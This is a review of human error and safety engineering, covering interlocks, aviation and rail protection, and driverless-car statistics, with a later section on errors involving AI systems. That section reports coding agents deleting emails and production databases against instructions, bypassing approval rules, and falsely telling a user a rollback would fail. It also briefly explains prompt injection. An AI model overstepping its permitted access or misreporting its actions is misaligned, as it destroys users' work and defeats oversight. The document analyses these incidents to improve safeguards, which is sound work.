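In their 2013 review, *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu explain that formal verification is attractive because many failures come from unexpected interactions between people and machines, and it can search the possible interactions. Analysts can also include operator errors in the search by describing how an operator should carry out a task, having a program add mistakes such as skipped steps, and checking whether any of these could lead to harm.

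Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, give the pilot a contract as if the pilot were another component. Their automation warns the pilot when a navigation sensor seems unreliable, and the pilot's contract is to accept or reject the warning in time. When they used software to explore what happens if the pilot does not respond, two requirements failed. One stated that the pilot would respond. The other restricted when an unreliable sensor could stay in use, and it failed in a two-step sequence where the aircraft kept using a bad sensor although a good one was available. In the version they built for a flight simulator, the automation can, under certain conditions, switch sensors itself if the pilot has not answered after five seconds. This replaces the assumption that the pilot will answer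 every warning with the assumption that the automation can identify which sensor is wrong.

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) represents the human with a psychological simulation that imitates how a driver perceives, remembers and decides, in steps of 50 milliseconds. One program uses the simulated driver's behaviour to build a small state machine that responds in roughly the same way. Another searches for a control strategy that keeps the car safe whatever this state machine does. Any strategy it finds guarantees safety as long as the human behaves like the state machine.

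Hajnorouzi and colleagues acknowledge that the state machine can only approximate the simulated driver. They plan to improve it through repeated testing but have not yet done so in their example. The simulated driver also only approximates a real one, and the guarantee does not cover either gap.

None of these methods shows how often an operator will do what the model describes. A model checker can find a sequence of events that leads to an accident, but P(*A* fails) has to come from observing people or from estimates like those in human reliability analysis. A fixed model also assumes that an operator behaves the same way on the first day as after five years of watching a controller that never fails, although the experiments on automation suggest that the operator's behavior would change.

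Models also omit factors their designers didn't think of. A model of the Tupolev's crew and TCAS would not have included the conflict between two instructions unless it also covered the controller. Boeing's simulator tests similarly left out the other alarms.

An engineer can avoid some of these problems by letting the modelled operator do anything, but can then prove much less. No advice from ACAS X is safe if the pilot may respond by diving towards the other aircraft. A guarantee that holds whatever the operator does requires a component that can overrule the operator, and that component can also overrule an operator who is right. Acting on a false sensor reading, MCAS repeatedly moved the stabilizer to push the nose down while pilots tried to raise it.

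## Engineering measures that reduced operator error

Technical guarantees can protect against some human errors, even though engineers can rarely prove what an operator will do. Many machines are safe without any prediction about their users. For example, a microwave oven stops when its door opens, so its makers never had to show that cooks remember to switch it off first.

Engineers can make an error harder to commit, block its effect, warn the operator in time to correct it, or take the operator out of the task. In the Canadian infusion-pump case, a label that printed only the hourly rate might have prevented the error. A pump that rejected excessive rates would have blocked its effect. At the factory pump, the four measures could look like this:

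| Measure | At the pump | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the error | The panel has buttons for 3, 4 and 5 bar instead of a keypad | The operator must choose the right button |
| Block its effect | A relief valve opens at 6 bar, whatever the operator types | A technician must set and maintain the valve |
| Warn of it | An alarm sounds if the target is above 6 bar | The operator must notice the alarm, believe it and act in time |
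| Remove the operator | A program sets the target from the production schedule | Engineers must get the program right, and planners the schedule |

### What a proved interlock guarantees

An interlock is a device that prevents a machine from doing something unless a condition is met, such as a door being closed. Railways have long used interlocks to keep signallers from setting conflicting routes. *Command, controlling and signalling*, from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, describes how mechanical interlocking developed into digital equivalents.

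Suppose that the factory pump has a hatch over its moving parts, and that the hazardous state is "hatch open, motor running". The interlock has two rules. The motor starts only if the hatch is closed, and opening the hatch stops the motor. An engineer can check every command in every safe state:

| Current state | Start | Stop | Open hatch | Close hatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, off | Closed, on | Closed, off | Open, off | Closed, off |
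| Closed, on | Closed, on | Closed, off | Open, off | Closed, on |
| Open, off | Open, off | Open, off | Open, off | Closed, off |

None of the 12 results is "open, on". If the pump starts in a safe state, one command leaves it in a safe state, so a second command does too, and so on for any number of commands. In symbols, with *x*(*t*, *u*) for the state at time *t* after the commands *u*, and *H* for the set of hazardous states,

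*x*(*t*, *u*) ∉ *H* for every *u* and every *t*.

Because the proof holds for every *u*, it needs no assumption about the operator's skill, training or motives. It covers slips, mistakes, violations and even a saboteur who uses only these four commands. It still assumes that the hatch switch reads correctly and that the motor stops at once.

Replacing an assumption about the operator with an interlock can greatly reduce the limit on the chance of failure. In the earlier example, the operator contributed 0.001 to a limit of 0.001002. With an interlock that fails once in 100,000 runs, the limit falls to 0.000012, about 84 times lower. A technical guarantee can therefore cover human error, as long as someone has specified the harm and the machine can block it.

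### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. For X-rays, it ran at high power and placed a metal plate in the beam to convert the electrons. The hazardous state was therefore high power with the plate out of the beam, and an operator could cause it by ordinary typing.

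*Example of Therac-25*, a short online account, describes how this happened to one patient, Ray Cox. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by accident and immediately changed it to "e" for electrons. The plate moved out of the beam, but the machine stayed at high power. When the operator started the treatment from another room, the computer displayed an error. From experience, the operator took this to mean that the machine had delivered no dose, and tried again.

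The operator had made a slip and caught it, but the quick correction set off the fault. According to an abstract of Leveson and Turner's article, operator error was sometimes involved in the overdoses, but the main causes were software errors and the manufacturer's poor software practices.

In February 1987 the manufacturer announced changes that included a hardware circuit to detect an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe the circuit as an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It did not depend on what the operator had typed or whether the programmers had found every bug. But it would not stop a normal dose from going to the wrong patient.

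These accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner say that most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the software's requirements, which is consistent with the specification errors in HSE's incidents. Engineers can make the same kind of error when they specify an interlock. Interlocks can also lose their independence from the software over time. In a later article, *The Therac-25*, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use.

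### Warnings of terrain

A machine can block an error only if it has a safe action to take instead. A radiation machine can switch off its beam, but an airliner has to keep flying, so engineers first tried to prevent crashes into mountains by warning the pilots.

In a controlled flight into terrain, a qualified crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle, apparently without realizing it. The United States required its airlines to carry ground proximity warning systems from 1974. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the early systems measured height above the ground with a radar altimeter. They helped reduce these accidents but gave little warning of steeply rising terrain.

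An older review by the CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, found that controlled flight into the ground was still the largest single cause in its figures, with more than 2,000 deaths, despite earlier hopes that such systems would reduce these accidents. International rules at the time required the equipment only on large aircraft certified from July 1979 and recommended it for older ones.

In the 1990s Honeywell developed an enhanced ground proximity warning system, which compares the aircraft's position with a nearly worldwide terrain database to warn of mountains ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a ridge near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Two studies for the FAA then concluded that the enhanced system could have prevented 95% to 100% of the accidents they analysed. The FAA required it on most turbine-powered US aeroplanes by March 2005.

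In the FAA report *SE001*, Potter (2006) calls the system "a stunning success". By May 2006, no US-registered aeroplane equipped with it had flown into terrain while under control, and the FAA's accident investigators unofficially knew of no such case anywhere in the world. Crashes of this kind were the leading cause of death in commercial aviation when the Commercial Aviation Safety Team first met. Only one of the 31 fatal jet accidents in Boeing's count for 2016 to 2025 was of this kind. The overall rate of fatal accidents also fell, so the rate of these crashes must have fallen even faster than their share.

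None of these figures is a rate per flight, though, and the strength of Potter's count of zero as evidence depends on how many flights it covers. Suppose aircraft without the system fly into terrain once in every 5 million flights on average. If the system had no effect, aircraft with it would still have a 37% chance of no such crash over 5 million flights, but only a 5% chance over 15 million. Potter wrote just 14 months after the deadline, so the later figures are stronger evidence.

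Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* credits the reduction to a generation of aircraft, introduced from the 1980s, that had electronic displays and better navigation as well as warning systems. Better navigation could prevent these accidents on its own, because a crew that knows its position seldom needs the warning. *Did Technology Improve Safety?*, a study of these accidents, finds that the situation improved after the warning equipment became mandatory in commercial aircraft. Most of the accidents it examined involved general aviation, where the requirement did not apply to every aircraft. This comparison suggests that the warning system helped, but private pilots also differ from airline crews in training and equipment. The system probably prevented many crashes, although these sources don't show how much of the reduction was due to it and how much to better navigation.

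A warning relies on the pilot to act, so a proof about it would need an assumption about the pilot's response, as with ACAS X. Airlines have pilots practice the response in simulators until it becomes instinctive. False alarms undermine this training, and Potter reports that the FAA wanted to check for them before requiring the system in helicopters.

### Automatic train protection

A train, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop safely, so railway equipment can brake the train when a driver makes an error, as well as warn the driver. *The Train Protection and Warning System*, from the Association for Project Management, lists four fatal accidents between 1989 and 1999 caused by trains passing stop signals. The system applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. By 2003 it was on all trains on the network and at more than 12,000 signals.

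ORR cites estimates that TPWS removed about 85% of the mainline risk from signals passed at danger. RSSB's *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), from the British rail industry's safety body, gives a 60% reduction, but for a wider set of risks that includes speeding and collisions with the buffers at the end of a line. Both figures can be right, for example if signals passed at danger accounted for half of the wider risk and TPWS cut that half by 85% and the rest by 35%. Both are estimates of risk, because the accidents are too rare to show a trend quickly.

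Drivers still pass red signals. RSSB counted 288 cases in 2023/24, 71 of which carried a potentially significant or severe risk. Yet ORR reports no mainline death from this cause since the Railway Safety Regulations 1999 came into force. A researcher who read only reports of fatal accidents might conclude that drivers no longer make this error.

TPWS covers only about 40% of the network, mostly at high-risk places, and does not monitor speed continuously. It also needs enough grip between wheel and rail for the brakes to work. RSSB cites collisions at Salisbury in 2021 and Talerddig in 2024, where low adhesion contributed to trains running past where they should have stopped. According to ORR's *Train protection systems*, British law requires a higher level of automatic protection wherever it is reasonably practicable. The European system provides that protection, but RSSB expects the move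 to it to take 30 years.

The American equivalent is positive train control, in which equipment on the locomotive automatically slows or stops a train that breaks a speed restriction or goes where it has no authority to go (Congressional Research Service, *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, 2018). By December 2020 it was working on all 57,536 miles of route where the law required it (Shepardson, *Transportation Dept. Announces Railroads, Transit Systems Meet Key Safety Deadline*, 2020).

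The case for requiring positive train control rested largely on past accidents. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Status Report* (2015) cites an NTSB list of 145 accidents over 46 years that the technology would have prevented, saving 300 lives and avoiding more than 6,700 injuries. This is a judgement made after the fact, not a measured effect.

The list averages about three accidents a year, so the chance of a year without one is only about 4%. A few years of data on preventable accidents could therefore be informative. Broader figures are less useful. Mineta Transportation Institute's *Rail Safety Opportunities for Progress* reports that the US train accident rate has fallen by 31% since 2005, but that rate includes accidents that train control cannot prevent, and most of the period was before the system was complete.

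### Driverless cars

Driverless cars remove the operator from the task, while partly automated cars still need a driver to supervise. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, warns that this supervision is monotonous and that many drivers trust partial automation too much.

Waymo runs robotaxis in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million miles. It found that the robotaxis had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers in the same areas, and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

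*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the study behind the institute's announcement, made an independent comparison for 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even tiny bumps by driverless cars to the federal government in those years, whereas people report only about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes, including those they judged "maybe". Of the crashes they kept, 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

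Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% lower. But Waymo's miles are spread across the cities in different proportions from human drivers' miles. Los Angeles, for example, has 41% of the human miles and only 10% of Waymo's. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's own mileage removes that difference:

| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate |
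|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 131 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 38 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 21 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 192 |

The reduction is then 67%, so the mix of cities hardly matters. The mix of streets may matter more, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Both sets of figures exclude freeways. The human baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it measures average driving rather than how well a careful person can drive.

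Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, again on surface streets only. They show 82% fewer crashes with any injury than its human baseline, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes, although Waymo's human baseline for these is about 2.5 times as high as theirs. Waymo adjusts its baseline for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also counts more of its own crashes as injury crashes. Because two such different methods give similar results, a large reduction is hard to dismiss.

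Driverless cars have lower injury rates partly because many of them carry no one who could be hurt. In Teoh's study, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more severe crashes of driverless cars from several companies, compared with 66% of similar crashes of human-driven cars. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. They weaken the evidence from injury figures more than the evidence from crash figures. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board.

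Deaths are harder to compare. At the human rate in Teoh's data, 50 million miles would include about one fatal crash, so Waymo's record of none in that study proves little. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a separate result on deaths. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate rates for other companies because those companies do not publish the necessary mileage.

### Errors that move to other people

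Removing the driver leaves programmers, mechanics and remote staff who can also make errors. Teoh and colleagues counted every crash that met their threshold, whoever was at fault, so their 68% figure already accounts for crashes these other people caused. If errors did move from drivers to them, the new errors led to far fewer crashes than the old ones.

Crash counts leave out some harm. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo cars have driven into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and got in the way of emergency vehicles. If a programmer gets the rule for school buses wrong, a whole fleet can repeat the mistake until the company changes the software, whereas a human driver's mistake involves only one car.

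Waymo's cars can send questions to a remote worker in unusual situations. Federal crash reports don't distinguish between a remote worker who steers the car and one who only answers its questions, so researchers cannot use them to work out how often remote workers contribute to crashes.

The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify, from these descriptions, which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang attributes this to the companies' framing of events. Anyone who uses these descriptions to determine whose error caused a crash will probably blame the other driver too often.

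Railways have more experience of errors moving elsewhere. ORR says that, now that train protection has reduced the danger from trains passing red signals, the largest signalling risks are speeding and "wrong-side" failures, in which faulty equipment lets a train continue towards danger. People can cause such failures when they design, install, test or maintain the equipment. The 1988 Clapham Junction accident resulted from a wrong-side failure, and ORR notes that automatic train protection would not have prevented it. The railway is also moving signallers into twelve large control centres, where combining workstations has sometimes given one person an unmanageable workload.

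### Overrides, bypasses and unspecified hazards

An interlock blocks only the hazards its designers specified, and some hazards are hard to specify. A person understands "the car must not obstruct an ambulance", but a proof needs an exact definition of "obstruct" that works on every street.

Designers also have to decide whether the operator may override a protection. Operators at Three Mile Island did great harm by overriding the automatic cooling, but the Lion Air crew that flew the plane the day before it crashed survived by switching off the motor that MCAS controlled.

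Suppose an interlock blocks 1,000 dangerous actions a year, and also two actions that an operator needs to take to prevent an accident. If operators have an override and use it in 90% of those emergencies, they prevent 1.8 accidents a year. The override is worth having if they also override 0.1% of the 1,000 correct blocks, which causes one accident a year, but not if they override 0.5%, which causes five. With an override, the proof also has to assume again that the operator won't use it at the wrong time.

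Protection can disappear altogether when equipment fails. Signalling equipment normally fails safe by stopping the trains, but passengers can't wait indefinitely, so staff use special procedures to get the trains moving again. ORR calls this "degraded" working and says it has few engineering controls and depends on people following the process and communicating well. When equipment almost never fails, staff get little real practice at this, much as pilots of automated aircraft get little practice at handling faults.

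Users can also disable a protection that gets in their way. The proof about the pump's hatch assumed that the switch correctly indicates the hatch's position. That assumption is false if a technician tapes the switch down to watch the motor turn with the hatch open. If the technician then forgets to remove the tape, the next operator won't know that the interlock is disabled. James Reason would call the taping a violation and the forgotten tape a lapse. A slow test mode that works with the hatch open would give technicians less reason to tape the switch.

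## Evidence on errors by authorized users of AI systems

Some programmers switch off an AI agent's protections because they slow the work down, much as the technician tapes down the switch on the pump's hatch. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions, such as editing files or running commands. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with these prompts switched off.

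These programmers are authorized users, and so is almost everyone else who uses AI. Few of them work under conditions like a pilot's.

### Who the users are

An airline pilot earns a licence by passing tests, practises emergencies in a simulator, follows written procedures and flies beside a second pilot. Users of AI usually lack some or all of this:

| Group | Training for the system | Task | Who checks the work | After an error |
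|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed operators, such as pilots | Required and tested | Set by procedures | Crew members and a regulator | The law requires reports of serious events |
| Members of the public | None required | Whatever they ask for | Usually nobody | A few cases reach the news |
| Professionals, such as lawyers and doctors | A licence for the profession, rarely for the AI tool | Set by the profession | Courts, hospitals or colleagues | A court or hospital may record it |
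| Developers who give agents access to systems | Technical skill, but no licence | Open-ended | Sometimes a colleague who reviews the code | Some post a report online |
| Organizations that deploy AI | Varies | Choosing the model, its access and its checks | Managers, and regulators in some industries | Often an internal record only |
| AI company staff | Specialist knowledge, but no licence | Building, testing and using models | Colleagues and internal rules | Mostly an internal review |

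An authorized user can also be an AI expert. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a director at Meta who works on alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend. An agent called OpenClaw started deleting her email in bulk and did not stop when she sent it commands from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, more than 200 emails were gone. She knew far more about AI than most users do, but she had no working way to stop the agent from her phone.

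Supervising an AI agent also differs from monitoring an autopilot, which is part of a pilot's job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe.

Organizations mostly contribute latent conditions. In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon's cloud computing business assigned a coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access and so bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. It deleted and recreated part of the system, and a service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Assigning the bug was an ordinary act, but it led to an outage because the company's permissions let an agent use an engineer's authority.

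### Borderline cases between error and misuse

Suppose a lawyer files a brief that cites a court case a chatbot invented. If the lawyer believed the case was real, this is a mistake. If the lawyer knew the court required a check and skipped it to meet a deadline, it is a violation. If the lawyer knew the case was invented and hoped to fool the judge, it is misuse. The brief is the same each time, so a court has to work out what the lawyer knew.

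An attacker can also misuse an agent through another person's authorized use. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, and an agent that reads it follows them. The user who asked the agent to read it may have made no error, or may have erred by letting an agent with access to passwords read pages from strangers.

Other cases are harder to classify. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop, and over three weeks customers persuaded it to give goods away and set prices to zero until the business went broke. The customers were allowed to talk to Claude and knew what they were asking for, but someone who did this as a joke is closer to Reason's drivers who speed for fun than to a thief.

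### What the incident collections show

Most evidence about AI accidents comes from collections of news reports. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which accepts public submissions about harms and near-harms. It held 874 incidents in January 2025, when *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) sorted them by type of failure. Wang and colleagues found 1,505 incidents in the database in June 2026.

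*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that aviation's incident reporting inspired the database, and argues that the database's focus on failures of implementation invites an emphasis on technical causes. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes one of its classification schemes, which covers the system's goal, its methods and technical causes such as insufficient training data. Someone classifying an incident under this scheme has little reason to record that a user misread the output. Older accident records were biased towards human error instead, because investigators who worked backwards from a crash came to the pilot's actions first.

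The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a larger monitor of AI incidents, but its entries are no substitute for an investigation. For example, its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which includes an AI-generated summary, refers to permanent data loss, but Fortune (2025) reports that the user recovered the data. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) took 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents involving children from this monitor. It codes one primary failure for each incident, the mechanism closest to the harm. Like the "critical reason" in the American road-crash survey, this coding hides earlier causes.

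Wang and colleagues combined AIID with a similar repository, AIAAIC, and kept 695 incidents in which something went wrong between an AI system and a person using or encountering it. Each incident could receive several codes. In 38% of incidents the system went beyond what the user had asked for or understood, and in 22% an error went unnoticed until it had affected something else. In a sample of the incidents their search had passed over, 8.2% belonged in the study, which suggests that they missed about 230. They classified what broke down rather than who was responsible, so their results don't show what share of incidents involved user error.

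*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) classifies the causes behind 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that would allow it. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and a single report can have several causes.

| Cause | Reports | Share of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| The model, such as deleting files it was asked to rename | 168 | 58% |
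| The surrounding software, such as a filter that blocks one delete command but not another | 218 | 75% |
| The user's review of the agent's actions | 105 | 36% |

The user's share is less than half of the 80% often quoted for aviation, but it depends just as much on how error is defined. In 31 of the 105 reports, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do, so the approval resembles the Canadian nurses' check against a confusing label. Leaving those out would lower the share. On the other hand, Zhong and colleagues excluded reports in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, and their category covers only the review of actions, not vague requests or missing backups. If errors by the people who wrote the surrounding software also count, human error played a part in at least 75% of the reports.

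Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm, and 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers report software faults. People who post there probably expect the software to be at fault.

### Why these collections cannot give rates

A collection of AI incidents contains no count of the times that nothing went wrong. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) warns that nobody can infer the probability of an incident from such data, because the number of deployed systems is unknown and some incidents go unreported. In symbols,

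*N* = *U* × *r* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of recorded incidents, *U* the number of uses, *r* the chance of an incident per use and *p* the chance that an incident enters the collection. For airlines, *U* is well known and *p* is close to 1 for crashes. For AI, a collection gives only *N*.

AIID grew by 72% between January 2025 and June 2026. If people used AI three times as much by the end and reporting stayed the same, the risk per use fell by 43%. If use stayed the same and journalists simply reported 72% more of the incidents, the risk did not change. (The database also adds older incidents, which complicates this further.)

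Shares are unreliable as well, because *p* depends on the kind of incident. Suppose that users' errors cause 900 incidents and faulty models cause 100. A user who follows bad advice on a tax form rarely makes the news, so suppose also that the collection includes 1% of the user errors but 20% of the model failures. It then lists nine user errors and 20 model failures, and users appear to cause 31% of incidents instead of 90%.

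### Invented citations in court filings

Courts are an unusually good source on professionals' errors, because an opponent or judge has a reason to look up every cited case and the ruling is often public. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, a lawyer had used ChatGPT, and the filings contained fabricated case law. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a worldwide database of such decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025, and Vaquill, a legal software company, reported a total of 2,184 by 10 October 2026.

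Many of these people were not lawyers. According to American Legal Blogger, 496 of the 1,598 cases listed in June 2026, or 31%, involved licensed attorneys. Most of the others presumably involved people representing themselves. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI, so these figures don't show that lawyers are more careful.

A separate count by Law360 Canada shows a similar rise, from seven Canadian decisions that flagged nonexistent cases in 2024 to 80 in 2025, with another 24 in the first ten weeks of 2026. Courts found or presumed that AI was involved in 82 of these 111 decisions, so the false citations in the other 29 may have had another cause. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, which would raise the count even if lawyers had not become more careless.

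The user's contribution to the error is the easiest to see. A lawyer is responsible for what a brief says and can look up a case in minutes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions court rules that require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, so skipping the check is a violation. Yet Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes that citations to nonexistent authorities persist despite court orders, formal ethics opinions and courses for lawyers.

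The model produced text that looked exactly like a real citation. Wang and colleagues point out that users in incidents like this can see the content and could verify it, but are misled by its apparent source. The same thing happened to the consulting firm Deloitte, whose A$440,000 report for an Australian government department included invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An outside academic noticed them after publication.

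The surrounding software passed the citations on without checking them. Legal research tools that first retrieve real documents do better but still produce false material in 17% to 33% of cases, according to research from 2025 that UNC Law Library cites. Even if a tool got only one citation in 50 wrong, a brief with 20 citations would have a 33% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰).

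Software can block part of this problem by looking up every citation and rejecting any case that does not exist. Charlotin has built a checker of this kind. It is much harder to specify whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument, so a lawyer still has to read the case.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a company founder, was building software with Replit's coding agent. He repeatedly told it to make no changes, but it ran destructive commands and deleted his company's live production database. It then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. He tried one anyway and got the data back. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, states that a rollback includes database changes.

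Lemkin contributed by running the agent where it could reach live data and by relying on typed instructions to restrain it. This was a mistake in Reason's sense, because the plan to protect the data was inadequate. It was an easy mistake to make, since the instructions were clear and a human programmer would have understood them.

The model made the deletion and the false statement about recovery. Models often fail in this way. In 56 of Zhong's 290 reports, the agent did not follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the software had condensed a long session to save space and dropped the instruction from the material the model was working from. Users can't see when this happens.

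The surrounding software let the agent reach the production database and did not enforce the freeze. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones only after the incident, Tom's Hardware reports. According to Fortune, the company also improved its rollback system and created a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Had the databases been separate, the same instructions and the same model failure would have destroyed only test data.

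| | Invented citations | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| User | Filed the brief without looking up the cases | Relied on typed instructions to protect live data |
| Model | Produced realistic citations to cases that do not exist | Deleted the data despite the instructions, and wrongly ruled out a rollback |
| Surrounding software | Did not check the citations | Gave the agent access to live data and did not enforce the freeze |

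Each of the three could have prevented the harm, so dividing the blame among them is as arbitrary here as it was for NACA's seaplane. The user had a much better chance to prevent it in the court case, because a lawyer has until the filing deadline to check, while an agent can act faster than anyone can react. A Cursor coding agent working for PocketOS deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. The access token it used had been issued for managing web domains but also allowed it to delete the database.

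*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes investigating such events by starting from the agent's immediate error, like misunderstanding a request, and then looking for the design choices and circumstances behind it. Reason's followers treat a pilot's error the same way, but here the agent is the operator and the user supervises it.

### How often people approve what they should refuse

Supervising an agent often means answering its requests for permission. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the requests were bad. A better test is to plant a request that nobody should approve and see whether users approve it.

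Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each tester's coding session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed. Adding a human reviewer after the automatic check would therefore have helped very little, although people might behave differently if they saw only a few doubtful commands.

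Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was using these results to justify making the automatic check the default. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This difference also favors the automatic check, but users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

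People did much better in an experiment with everyday tasks. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action approved 40% of these seven. The figure falls to 32% without a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved and many travellers might welcome.

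Another 35 people first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Even with these rules, they let through 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added some participants to this group later without random assignment, and nobody stood to lose any money, so the size of the difference between this group and the others is uncertain.

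In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action refused most of the unrequested ones, whereas Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and numbered at most 18. The testers had to interpret computer commands, sometimes after dozens of others. The people and tasks also differed, but the contrast suggests that some of the error comes from the prompts, which designers can change. Plain wording is not enough, though, because Yan's participants who set their own rules read the same descriptions and still approved most of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

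Experience seems to change how people supervise. According to The Decoder, an Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (The Greek Courier (2026) reprints the figures). They may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That is reasonable if a mistake takes minutes to do harm, but it would not have prevented the harm at PocketOS.

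### Doctors' detection rates after exposure to AI

Relying on AI may also affect how people work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and from then on the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the AI was used. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

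The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

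The main rival explanation is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remained. She also notes that they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before it arrived. That could mean their skill had fallen, or that the new patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas per patient did not change.

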